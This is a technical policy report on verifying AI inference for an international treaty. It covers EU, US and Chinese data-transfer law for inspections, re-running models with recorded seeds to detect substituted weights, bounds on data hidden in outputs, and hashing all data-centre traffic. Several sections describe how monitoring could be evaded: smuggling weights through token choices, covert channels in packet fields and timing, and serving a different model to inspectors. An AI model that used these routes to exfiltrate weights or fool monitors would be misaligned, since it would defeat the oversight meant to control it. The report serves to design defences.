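Letting an outsider view personal data is enough to count as a transfer under the GDPR. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely and the company had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there. TikTok appealed. An inspector from a foreign ministry who read prompts on a screen in a Paris data centre would probably also be receiving a transfer. Basing the inspectorate in Vienna, like the International Atomic Energy Agency,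 would not avoid the transfer rules, because they also cover international organisations. The GDPR defines these to include any body that two or more countries set up by agreement, wherever its offices are.

The GDPR's transfer rules also apply to data already outside the EU. A user in Lyon who types into a service run directly from California is not making a transfer, because a private user is neither a controller nor a processor. But the Californian company is subject to the GDPR for that conversation, and giving the text to inspectors later would be a transfer.

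### Four ways to export under the GDPR

The simplest legal basis for the transfer is an adequacy decision under Article 45 of the GDPR. If the European Commission finds that a country or international organisation protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's, companies may send data there without further permission. In July 2025 the Commission adopted its first such decision for an international organisation, the European Patent Organisation. A treaty inspectorate could seek the same status if it had its own data protection rules and an independent supervisor. The decision would cover only the inspectorate, so an inspector could not use it to pass prompts to a ministry at home.

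Article 46 of the GDPR allows transfers under a legally binding and enforceable instrument between public authorities, and the treaty itself could be that instrument. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) list what it would have to contain: enforceable rights for the people whose data is transferred, limits on passing the data on, extra safeguards for sensitive data, and independent supervision and redress.

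Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's judgment or a foreign authority's decision requiring a company to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The EDPB applies this rule to any official request from a foreign authority, whatever its name or purpose, so a foreign inspector's order has no legal force in the EU without such an agreement. Article 48 does not itself permit a transfer, so the company still needs a legal basis under Article 6 and a ground for transfer elsewhere in Chapter V. If a treaty obliged the company to answer inspectors, the Article 6 basis would be legal obligation. If the treaty only allowed it to answer, the basis could be public task, provided EU or national law supported it.

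Most such treaties provide for cooperation between governments. The EDPB knew of few agreements that let foreign authorities approach private companies directly, and the one example it gave, a protocol to the Cybercrime Convention, was not yet in force. Where a treaty provides only for cooperation between authorities, companies should generally refer the foreign authority to the national one. An AI treaty could follow that pattern and have a national inspectorate collect the sample. If the provider is only a processor, as it is for the hospital, it must also tell its customer about the request, unless EU or national law forbids this. The hospital could then instruct the provider to refuse, so the legislation would have to cover that case expressly.

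Article 48 refers to the authorities of third countries, so its wording may not cover an order from an international body. That would not help the inspectors much, because the rest of Chapter V covers transfers to international organisations too.

Article 49 of the GDPR permits some transfers for important reasons of public interest. Regulators interpret it narrowly and reserve it mainly for occasional transfers. It might cover one set of logs in an urgent investigation of a suspected illegal training run, but it would not cover a random sample of 10,000 prompts every day.

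### The treaty with Canada that the Court stopped

The closest precedent for a verification treaty failing on privacy grounds is a draft agreement on airline bookings that the EU and Canada signed in 2014. Before departure, airlines would have sent a Canadian authority the passenger name record (PNR) of everyone flying between the EU and Canada, for use against terrorism and serious transnational crime. A PNR contains the passenger's name, itinerary, payment and contact details, and any free-text remarks. The European Parliament asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether the draft was compatible with EU law. Verfassungsblog's *Data Protection, Data Transfers, and International Agreements* (2017) describes the answer as the Court's first ruling on whether a draft international agreement complies with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

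In *Opinion 1/15 of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted much of the scheme for sending passenger records to Canada. It held that a treaty that Parliament must approve can serve as the "law" the Charter requires for an interference with privacy. It also held that public security could justify even serious interference. The Commission had told the Court that processing the records led to 178 arrests among 28 million travellers in one year. The Court let Canada receive everybody's records without suspicion, because exempting some categories of passenger would have allowed dangerous people to avoid the check. Drafters of an AI treaty could use the same argument for sampling from all users, since a prover could route forbidden work through any users who were exempt.

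Even so, the EU could not conclude the agreement as it stood. The table lists the main clauses that failed and the corresponding terms of the replacement, the *Agreement between Canada and the European Union on the transfer and processing* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

| Subject | Why the 2014 draft failed | The replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Data fields | Vague headings, such as frequent-flyer details ending in "etc.", all available contact information, and free-text remarks | Lists the frequent-flyer and contact details; drops "general remarks" but keeps supplementary and special-service information |
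| Sensitive data (health, religion and so on) | Canada could receive and use them without a sufficient justification | Canada may not process them and must delete any it receives |
| Other uses | Too loosely worded permission to use records for administrative oversight and court orders | Court-ordered use only in proceedings tied to the treaty's purposes or to protect the rights of an accused |
| Use after arrival | No requirement for new grounds and independent approval | New objective grounds and prior review by a court or independent body, except in urgent cases or to test the screening criteria |
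| Storage after departure | Up to five years for everyone, including passengers who posed no apparent risk | Up to five years, but only where objective elements suggest the record could help; Canada masks identities within 30 days |
| Passing data to other countries | Canada decided for itself whether their protection was good enough | Only to countries with a comparable EU agreement or an adequacy decision, with an exception for imminent threats |
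| Telling passengers | Only general information on a website | Written notice to the individual once this no longer endangers an investigation, within reasonable efforts |
| Oversight | Possibly by a body that took instructions from another | By independent public authorities |

An AI treaty that sent prompts to inspectors would have the most trouble with the first two rows. Prompts are entirely free text, and the Court objected to the free-text heading because it set no limit on what Canada might receive and could contain information "entirely unrelated to the purpose of the transfer". Chat logs can also touch on any aspect of private life, whereas the Court found that the draft left the essence of privacy intact partly because booking records reveal only certain aspects, those connected with flights between Canada and the EU.

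The replacement agreement's solution for sensitive data, which is to delete it, would not work for a re-run, because a re-run needs the exact prompt. Canada can delete a note about a passenger's health and still have a usable booking record, but an inspectorate that cut the diagnosis from the cardiologist's letter would no longer have the exact prompt.

The treaty's defenders can reply that the Court's concern about sensitive data was mainly discrimination, since officials might treat a passenger's religion or ethnic origin as a sign of danger. The Court demanded a "precise and particularly solid justification" on grounds other than fighting terrorism and crime, and found none in the Canadian draft. A re-run makes no use of anyone's religion or illness, and it needs the exact input, which is at least a precise reason. Most of the Court's other objections concerned profiling, long storage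 and reuse, which a treaty could forbid. A scheme would probably fail the same test if inspectors read prompts, but it would have a reasonable chance of passing if a sealed machine compared tokens and then deleted them.

The replacement agreement also shows how slow this process can be. According to the European Parliament, negotiators reached a preliminary agreement in October 2023, more than six years after the ruling. Wahl's *Council Concluded EU-Canada PNR Agreement* reports that the Council concluded the new text in April 2025 and that Canada still had to ratify it. In April 2026 the EU's legal database still gave no date of entry into force. The agreement includes a clause that it is not a precedent for other arrangements, and the Court has not ruled on it. When a threat is imminent, it allows Canada to pass data to a country that gives only a written assurance, a safeguard that looks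 weaker than what the Court asked for.

### The unsettled link to the United States

Since 2000 the Commission has found American protection adequate three times, each time for companies that sign up to a set of privacy commitments. The Court annulled the first arrangement, Safe Harbor, in 2015 and the second, Privacy Shield, in 2020, in cases arising from complaints by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. In the second judgment, *Schrems II*, it held that American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no independent tribunal to complain to. It left in place the standard contractual clauses, the Commission's approved contract terms for data exports, but required exporters to check that the recipient could honour them under its own country's law.

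The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023. The French MP Philippe Latombe asked the EU's General Court to annul it. Because he sued directly instead of going through a national court, he also had to show that the framework affected him directly and personally before he could bring the case (EU Law Analysis, 2025). The General Court dismissed the action on 3 September 2025. Latombe appealed on 31 October (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025), and the appeal was still undecided on 19 November 2026 (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026). He argues that the US Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance, lacks independence, and that intelligence agencies collect data in bulk without prior authorisation.

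In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. This created a new difficulty for the framework, because the FTC enforces it against companies and EU law requires independent oversight. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, Schrems' campaign group noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the EU's decision and calls for an orderly withdrawal. The EDPB asked for a review in July. In November, American and EU officials told a conference that the ruling had no practical effect, and the EU official added that it mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access. Schrems was preparing another lawsuit, but the framework remains in operation, with more than 3,700 participating companies.

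Even if the EU-US Data Privacy Framework survived the lawsuits, it would be a poor legal basis for inspections because it covers only exports to participating companies. It could cover sending the letter from an Irish subsidiary to its American parent, but not to an American inspector. The lawsuits also suggest that an inspectorate would need data protection supervisors whom governments could not remove. Otherwise, its critics would make the argument that noyb now makes about the Federal Trade Commission.

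### What American and Chinese law forbid

The US Department of Justice has restricted bulk exports of Americans' sensitive data since April 2025. Its rule names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as countries of concern. It also applies to "covered persons", such as companies at least half owned by those countries and people who work for their governments. The rule prohibits or restricts certain commercial dealings that would give these countries or persons access to bulk data, including data sales and supplier and employment contracts. The threshold for bulk data is 10,000 people for health or financial data and 100,000 for ordinary identifiers, counted over twelve months. Wilful violations can lead to prison.

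Encrypted and pseudonymised data also count, so the EU Court's argument that data may be personal for one holder but not another would be no defence here. A daily sample could reach the threshold quickly. If inspectors took 10,000 texts a day and 200 of them each revealed the health of a different American, they would have health data on 10,000 Americans after 50 days.

The rule probably would not apply to compulsory inspections, since handing over logs under a legal duty is hardly a commercial dealing. Even if it did, there is an exemption for transactions that federal law requires or authorises, or that take place under an international agreement to which the United States is a party. The rule's examples of such agreements include ones with China on customs and on legal assistance in criminal matters. An AI treaty could therefore allow Chinese inspectors to see such data without any amendment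 to the rule.

Other American laws would remain in force. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids certain providers from disclosing the contents of communications, and lawyers disagree about whether this covers chatbot companies. Congress could settle the question in the law that implements the treaty.

China restricts disclosure according to where the data are stored. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, organisations and individuals in China may not give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same rule to personal information. Both laws took effect in 2021. In serious cases, companies that violate Article 36 risk fines of up to 5 million yuan and the loss of their licences.

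Neither article names the approving authority or makes clear whether an international inspectorate is a foreign law enforcement body. But both direct the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties that China has joined, and the Personal Information Protection Law also allows exports on conditions set by such a treaty. This gives China a way to comply, but the treaty would have to contain the approval in advance. If Chinese officials could approve or refuse each release, they could withhold the logs that showed a violation, and a verifier could not tell a privacy objection from a cover-up. A data protection clause would not settle the separate objections to releasing logs that contain state secrets.

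### One prompt under several laws

Suppose the patient lives in Lyon and uses an American company's chatbot. The company's Irish subsidiary is the data controller for European users, the model runs on machines in Singapore, and the inspectorate employs both Chinese and American staff. The EU, the United States, Singapore and China have all ratified the treaty.

| Step | Laws that apply | What the treaty could override |
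|---|---|---|
| The patient sends the letter to the Irish subsidiary | GDPR, EU Charter | GDPR rules, if the EU itself concludes the treaty; not the Charter |
| The subsidiary passes it to its parent and on to Singapore | GDPR export rules: the Data Privacy Framework for a participating parent, usually standard contractual clauses for Singapore | No need, because companies already do this |
| Machines in Singapore produce the answer, and the company stores the log | GDPR, Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act, and American powers to demand data that a US company holds abroad | Singapore's act, because Singapore has joined |
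| The company releases the text to the inspectorate | GDPR export rules, Singapore's export rules, and the US bulk-data rule if the whole sample is large enough | All three, but neither the Charter nor the US Constitution |
| American and Chinese inspectors see the text | The inspectorate's own rules and the intelligence laws of both home countries | It could forbid inspectors to report content home, but would have to make this effective |

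Several laws apply at once because each has different criteria for jurisdiction. The GDPR applies based on the user's location or the company's establishment in Europe, American disclosure powers apply based on the company, and Singapore's act applies to data handled in Singapore.

Two of the restrictions that matter most between the United States and China don't protect this French patient. The American bulk-data rule covers data about Americans, so the letter does not count towards its thresholds. The Chinese articles cover data stored in China, and the letter was never sent there. If the patient had used a Chinese chatbot that stored its logs in China, the inspectorate would have needed Chinese approval to see the letter, and the GDPR would also have applied to the Chinese company.

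A European court would worry most that foreign inspectors could pass user data to their own governments. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and the EU's Court of Justice has already objected twice to American surveillance. A treaty could give inspectors legal immunity and penalise leaks, but EU judges would ask whether those protections worked in practice. An inspector who received only a verdict from a sealed machine would have no user data to pass on.

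A treaty's legal rank also varies by jurisdiction. An agreement that the EU concludes ranks above the GDPR and below the Charter. In *Kadi* (2008), the Court annulled an EU measure that froze a man's assets on the instructions of the UN Security Council, because he had no fair chance to contest it. Even a UN mandate would therefore not displace fundamental rights. If France alone ratified the treaty, it could not use the treaty to set aside the GDPR, which allows member states to make agreements involving data transfers only as far as these do not affect EU law. In the United States, a treaty or the statute that implements it can replace an earlier statute but cannot override the Constitution. The Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches generally does not extend to a French citizen in France, so it would protect the company and its American users but not the patient. China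 has no court that can strike down a treaty, and its political leadership would make the decision. If Singapore had not joined the treaty, its law would have applied in full, because a treaty binds only the states that join it.

Timing matters most for the EU, where a member state, the Commission, the Council or the European Parliament can ask the Court for an opinion on a draft treaty. If the opinion is negative, the treaty cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the member states change the EU's founding treaties. The Court took more than two years to answer in the Canadian case, so AI negotiators would do well to ask it about the inspection clauses before they settle the rest.

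## How can a re-run show which model produced an answer?

A sealed machine that released only a verdict would still need a reliable way to tell whether the declared model wrote the patient's answer. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the model would rarely give the same answer if asked the same question again. But a computer generates the randomness, so a provider can record how it arose and a verifier can repeat each choice.

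### How a model picks each token

For each position in an answer, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. The software then gives a token with score ℓᵢ a probability proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/T), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks a token other than the highest-scoring one. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token. At a temperature of 1, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the least likely ones.

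The software generates the random numbers for this draw from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. It computes each of these numbers as −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The results follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token's chance of being picked exactly matches its probability. The choice looks random to the user, but anyone who has the scores, the temperature and the seed can work out which token the software should have picked.

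The patient's log entry contained no seed. A treaty log would need one, along with the temperature and the rule for discarding unlikely tokens.

### Why an honest re-run can differ

Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A model's scores come from large sums that a chip computes in parallel, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip is processing together. The batch size changes constantly with demand. According to *Vosti* (2026), the results can also change when the software that schedules requests splits long prompts, reuses stored intermediate results or uses speculative decoding, which computes several candidate tokens ahead of time.

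The effect is small but measurable. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. They arranged the answers as a tree that branches wherever two answers diverge. About 95% of the points in the tree had a single continuation, and nearly all the others had two. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on their own machines, 99.8% of the points had a single continuation.

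If a re-run picks even one different token, such as "beside" instead of "on" after "the cat sat", the rest of the answer changes too, because the model continues from the text so far. The verifier therefore feeds the recorded prompt and answer through the model together, rather than generating a new answer, and gets the scores for every position at once, each conditional on the recorded text before it. This is also faster than generating the answer, because the chips can work on all positions in parallel. Rinberg and colleagues put the typical speedup at three to ten times.

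### Measuring how far a token falls short

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, built a test on this procedure and called it Token-DiFR, short for "divergence from reference". For each position the verifier takes its own scores, regenerates the Gumbel noise gᵢ from the recorded seed, and computes a total for every candidate:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The candidate with the largest total is the expected winner. The verifier then subtracts the total of the token in the log:

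shortfall = (largest z) − (z of the recorded token)

If the recorded token is the expected winner, the shortfall is zero. In this example with invented numbers, the patient's reply has reached the word "Please", the temperature is 1, and only four tokens can be chosen.

| Candidate | Score ℓ | Probability | Noise g | Total z | Shortfall if this token is in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | 4.0 | 53% | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
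| check | 3.5 | 32% | 1.1 | 4.6 | 0 |
| call | 2.5 | 12% | −0.3 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| stop | 1.0 | 3% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

Without the seed, a verifier would find both "ask" and "check" plausible, but the seed shows that the declared model would have produced "check". If the provider had secretly used a different version of the model that scored "check" at 3.0, the total for "check" would have been 4.1, and "ask" would have won with 4.2. When the verifier re-ran the declared model, "ask" would have scored 0.4 less than "check".

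Rounding can also produce a shortfall, though usually a tiny one. If the noise for "ask" had been 0.59, the two totals would have been 4.59 and 4.60, and a rounding difference of 0.02 on the provider's machine could have reversed their order. The verifier would then have found a shortfall of 0.01. One token is therefore weak evidence, so the test averages the shortfalls over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues cap very large values, including those of tokens that the verifier's settings would have discarded, so that a few outliers do not dominate the average. The verifier raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold that it sets beforehand from runs it knows to be honest.

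### How many tokens the test needs

Karvonen and colleagues tried the test on Llama 3.1 8B and on two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 chat prompts in up to 512 tokens each. To see how much honest runs vary, they changed the type of Nvidia chip, the number of chips, and the program running the model. They then made changes that a verifier should catch, mainly storing the model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, storing its working memory (the cache) in 8 bits, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, and using the wrong seed. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of its tokens exactly matched the verifier's.

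A second method tested in the same paper, Activation-DiFR, compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to its scores. A model may produce more than 4,000 of these for each token. The provider multiplies them by a random matrix that both sides know, which reduces them to perhaps eight numbers, and stores these as a fingerprint. The verifier does the same during the re-run and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. This distance gives evidence about which model ran, even when the tokens match.

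The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. A value of 0.5 means the test did no better than guessing, and 1 means it separated honest and altered batches perfectly. The figures come from the stricter of two published sets, which is limited to thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches.

| Change to the model or its settings | Tokens alone | With activation fingerprints |
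|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 after 300 tokens | No better than guessing after 16 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 0.977 after 300; 1.000 after 1,000 | 0.985 after 2 tokens; 1.000 after 4 |
| Cache in 8 bits | 0.930 after 3,000; 1.000 after 10,000 | 0.929 after 8 tokens; 0.998 after 16 |
| Temperature 1.1 | No better than guessing after 10,000 | No better than guessing after 16 |

The paper's headline figure, above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, comes from the less strict measure. The patient's answer had 1,000 tokens including the reasoning, so by these results it would be enough to expose 4-bit weights by itself. Exposing an 8-bit cache would take about ten such answers. Fingerprints detect changes to the model much faster, but they cannot detect a wrong seed or temperature, because they show that the text and the activations fit together, not that the model chose the text.

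The temperature result was poor because the honest runs came from a mixture of chips, which made the normal variation look large. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the honest programs deviated from the others about as much as an 8-bit cache did, and the researchers left it out of their main results. Treaty parties would likewise have to agree on which software counts as running the declared model, because the test cannot distinguish a permitted difference from a forbidden one.

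A 4-bit copy is still much the same model, so a different model should be easier to detect. A copy that someone had secretly trained further would matter more for a treaty, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test one. Whether a re-run would detect it presumably depends on how much the extra training had changed the scores.

### How much information an answer could still hide

Rinberg and colleagues applied the same idea to the theft of model weights. Someone who controlled a provider's servers might try to smuggle the weights out inside ordinary answers, and a treaty verifier would similarly worry that declared traffic carried something undeclared. The researchers calculated the most information that any sender could hide in tokens the verifier would accept, rather than measuring how often they caught particular attacks.

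The number of acceptable tokens at each position limits how much a sender can convey there. With n acceptable tokens, the sender can convey up to log₂ n bits, which is one bit for two tokens and nothing if rounding leaves only one. A verifier who accepted any token would allow about 16 bits per position. Rinberg and colleagues estimated that only about 2% of positions leave any real choice. If each of those had two acceptable tokens, the average would be 0.02 bits per token.

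The tests covered Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 500 real chat prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hidden information stayed below 0.5% of the unchecked maximum, or roughly 0.08 bits per token on the 16-bit baseline. That would slow theft of a model by a factor of more than 200, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of honest tokens the verifier would wrongly flag at this setting. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻² (1%), but the list of contributions gives 10⁻² % (0.01%). The graphs plot the rate in percent, so the abstract is probably missing a percent sign. If errors were independent, a 500-token answer would have at least one false flag about 5% of the time at a rate of 0.01%, but more than 99% of the time at a rate of 1%.

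The 200-fold figure also depends on the output text. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) measured a slowdown of only 60- to 118-fold for some outputs, depending on the model's architecture. A treaty relying on such a bound should use the lower range.

### Adding up evidence over time

Even a small error rate produces many false flags when a verifier checks answers every day for years. At 0.01% per token, 70,000 honest tokens would produce about seven. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that honest re-runs of four models disagreed with the log on 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens, and that between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one disagreement. When they set the classifier from Rinberg and colleagues to raise an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous, it raised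 one in at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers. Rinberg and colleagues had left the rule for combining flags to whoever deployed the system.

The new method, published in October 2026, keeps a running total of evidence instead. It starts at 1, and after each answer the verifier multiplies it by

1 + λ × (A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer is suspicious, meaning it contains a disagreement too wide to be a likely rounding effect, and 0 otherwise. The verifier uses trusted runs to set q, a cautious estimate of how often honest answers are suspicious, and λ determines how strongly each answer counts. Suppose q is 0.05 and λ is 10. A suspicious answer then multiplies the evidence by 10.5, and any other answer halves it. If 5% of an honest provider's answers are suspicious, the evidence stays the same on average (0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1), but three suspicious answers in a row would raise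 it from 1 to about 1,158.

The verifier raises an alarm when the evidence against a provider reaches 200. Evidence against an honest provider does not tend to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Adding another 1 in 200 for the chance of a bad estimate of q brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1%. The actual method runs seven versions with different definitions of "too wide" and averages them.

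In the experiments, the method never raised an alarm on honest traffic. When answers carried 0.10 to 0.18 hidden bits per token, it raised an alarm in every trial, typically after 6 to 14 answers. Below about 0.05 bits per token, the results depended on the model. For Qwen3-32B, the method detected 0.026 bits per token in every trial, typically after 85 answers, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B it raised no alarm at 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that leaks at such low rates might be too slow to expose a whole model's weights but could still expose small secrets.

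The 1% guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the software resemble those in the trusted runs. A provider that updates its software every few weeks would need a new calibration each time, and inspectors would have to be sure that the calibration traffic was genuine.

### Making the re-run exact

The verifier would not need these statistics if it could reproduce the provider's rounding. Several groups have come close since 2025. One approach is to write the chip's software so that the batch size no longer affects the rounding. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and another popular program, SGLang, have adopted it. The first version, from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reduced the chips' throughput by about 20%. DeepSeek's report on its V4 models describes the slowdown from this approach as minimal. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads requests to standard sizes. For each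 of three models, 32 prompts gave identical short outputs whether they ran alone or in a batch of 32. In *EigenAI* (2026), 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 chips matched bit for bit, but the scores differed by about one part in ten million between H100s and the older A100s.

A treaty could also let the provider keep its software unmodified. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) re-ran inference in unmodified programs and got identical results whenever five things were the same: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the chips shared the work, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes during operation, and recording it takes one whole number per step. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors. In one test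 on a small Qwen model, it predicted 71 million intermediate values without error. A verifier could therefore check the provider's work without owning the same chips.

The computing required looks manageable. Cankaya calculates that re-running 3,200 randomly chosen requests a day on a large model would take about three server processors, counting only the raw arithmetic, and at least ten times as many with the emulation included. That sample would have a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreported one record in a thousand.

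The emulator has been shown to work only for Nvidia chips, and it does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Most frontier models are of this type. One of the models Cankaya tested, Kimi K2 Thinking, gave varying results even under fixed conditions because of how its compressed weights were processed. Neither Karvonen and colleagues nor Rinberg and colleagues tested speculative decoding, which many providers use, but they expect their method to carry over if the provider records how it accepted each token.

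### What a match proves

A match shows that the recorded answer is what the declared weights would produce from the recorded prompt, settings and seed, apart from rounding. It does not show that the patient sent that prompt or received that answer. Rinberg and colleagues assume a tamper-proof log, a random sample that nobody can predict, and seeds that an attacker cannot influence. These assumptions are reasonable for a company guarding against a thief in its own servers, but treaty inspectors would have to secure the log, sample and seeds themselves.

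A match also leaves open whether the declarations are complete, and whether the model is safe or the request lawful.

### The price in privacy

The verifier needs the exact prompt, the exact answer and any reasoning in between, because each token's scores depend on all the text before it. The models in these experiments took only text, so the method would need separate tests on images such as the patient's photograph.

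The re-run does not require other people's text, even though the patient's request shared a chip with theirs. Cankaya found that the number of neighbouring requests could change the results but their content never did. Exact re-runs would also reduce the amount of text inspectors need for each finding, because an exact test gives a clear result for a single answer, while a statistical test may have to pool thousands of tokens from several users to detect a small change. Where the re-run happens and who holds the text in the meantime matter at least as much, and both depend on the design of the whole inspection.

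Activation fingerprints do not remove the need to store text, because the verifier has to recompute them from the text. They may also reveal the text themselves. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that under standard conditions two different prompts almost never give a model the same internal state. The paper also presents a program that recovers the exact prompt from the activations at every position. The program works from left to right, trying possible tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded activations.

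Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different method to recover prompts from the activations of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly and concluded that the activations are as sensitive as the text. On the same kind of prompt, the program from Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all of the text, taking 0.65 seconds per token.

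Both methods need the model's weights. An outsider who stole the fingerprints would not have a closed model's weights, but a verifier equipped for re-runs would.

These attacks used complete activations, and neither paper tested the condensed fingerprints of Activation-DiFR. Condensing removes most of the data, but perhaps not enough to prevent reconstruction of the text. Identifying one token among 100,000 takes about 17 bits, and a fingerprint of eight one-byte numbers holds 64. Rounding differences would reduce that margin somewhat. Storing a fingerprint only at every 32nd token would help more, since anyone reconstructing the text would have to guess 32 tokens at a time. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse fingerprints still worked well in their easier cases.

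TOPLOC, an older fingerprint, stores the positions and values of the 128 largest activations. Some evidence from image models suggests that this design could reveal a user's input. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) reconstructed pictures from the largest activations and scored their similarity to the originals. Positions alone gave 0.428, almost as much as positions and values together (0.435), while complete activations gave 0.559 and random positions 0.142. Until someone tests condensed fingerprints on text, a provider would be wise to protect fingerprints as carefully as prompts. If re-runs are exact, it could instead store a hash of one late activation, which would not expose the text in this way.

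### Asking the verifier's own questions

Inspectors could avoid user data by sending the provider questions of their own. At a temperature of zero they would not need a seed, because the model should always choose the token with the highest score. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that sold access to Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each one 2,000 prompts and checked about 500,000 tokens of output against their own copy of the model. The results for Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with what those companies advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more, but for Cerebras and DeepInfra much of the difference probably came from an older template for formatting the chat. A large deviation therefore called for a closer look but did not prove that a provider had substituted another model.

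The method has become harder to use on the newest systems. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that hosted models' answers vary even at a temperature of zero and that current frontier models may not let the customer set a temperature. Other researchers have compared the overall pattern of many answers, which needs no seed, but according to Karvonen and colleagues, one such test could not reliably distinguish an 8-bit version of a model from the original.

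The more basic weakness is that the questions test only the model that answers them, so a provider could run the declared model for inspectors and a different one for the patient. Inspectors could make this harder by posing as ordinary customers, but only on public services. On those services, their own questions would be an easy first check, since the most likely fault is an honest mistake. To establish which model answered the patient, they would have to re-run the patient's own request.

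## How can inspectors check a whole data centre from hashes?

A re-run can show which model answered the patient only if the provider hands over the true record of the request, and it cannot reveal requests the provider left out. To check a whole data centre, inspectors would want a record of everything that entered and left it, made by equipment the provider could not fool. The provider would refuse to give them the text. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published in June 2026 by Naci Cankaya and four co-authors, proposes a design that aims to satisfy both sides. A device on every network link between the data centre and the outside would hash all the traffic and send the inspectors only the hashes. The inspectors would later pick some hashes at random, and the provider would have to send the matching data to a sealed facility for checking. Nobody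 has yet demonstrated a complete device.

### What the device does to a message

The patient's letter reaches the data centre encrypted. A computer at the edge of the site decrypts it, and an internal network carries it to the chips. The designers would put their device between that computer and the chips, where it handles readable text. If an operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the device would hash the encrypted version, and the operator would have to store the encryption keys with the text so that the facility could decrypt the captured traffic later. A large site would need many of these devices working in parallel.

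The answer leaves by the same route in small packets, often with a single token in each. Every packet also has technical fields, such as port numbers and sequence numbers, whose values the sender can partly choose. A cheat could use these fields to send hidden data. For example, choosing between port 5000 and port 5001 for each connection sends one bit, which at 1,000 connections a second adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The device therefore overwrites the fields with random values and keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right place. The gaps between packets could also carry a code, so the device holds packets for a fraction of a second and releases them on a fixed schedule. It hashes the packets' contents in groups (150 packets in the designers' example).

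### How two rivals could trust the same device

Neither side would accept a sealed box built by the other, and neither can be sure that an advanced chip has no hidden functions. The design therefore lets each side watch the other's equipment through optical splitters. A splitter is a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre and sends a copy down a second fibre. It has no processor or software to tamper with.

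The verifier's own processor computes the hashes, so the cardiologist's letter passes through a machine that the provider does not trust. But only one fibre leads from that processor to the verifier. The provider puts a splitter on this fibre to get a copy of everything the processor sends, and compares the copy with hashes it computes from its own traffic. If the processor sent part of the letter instead of a hash, the provider would notice. The processor could also try to leak information by sending hashes slightly early or late, so the stream passes through a provider-owned buffer that evens out the timing. The verifier has another splitter after the buffer to check that the provider has not changed any hashes.

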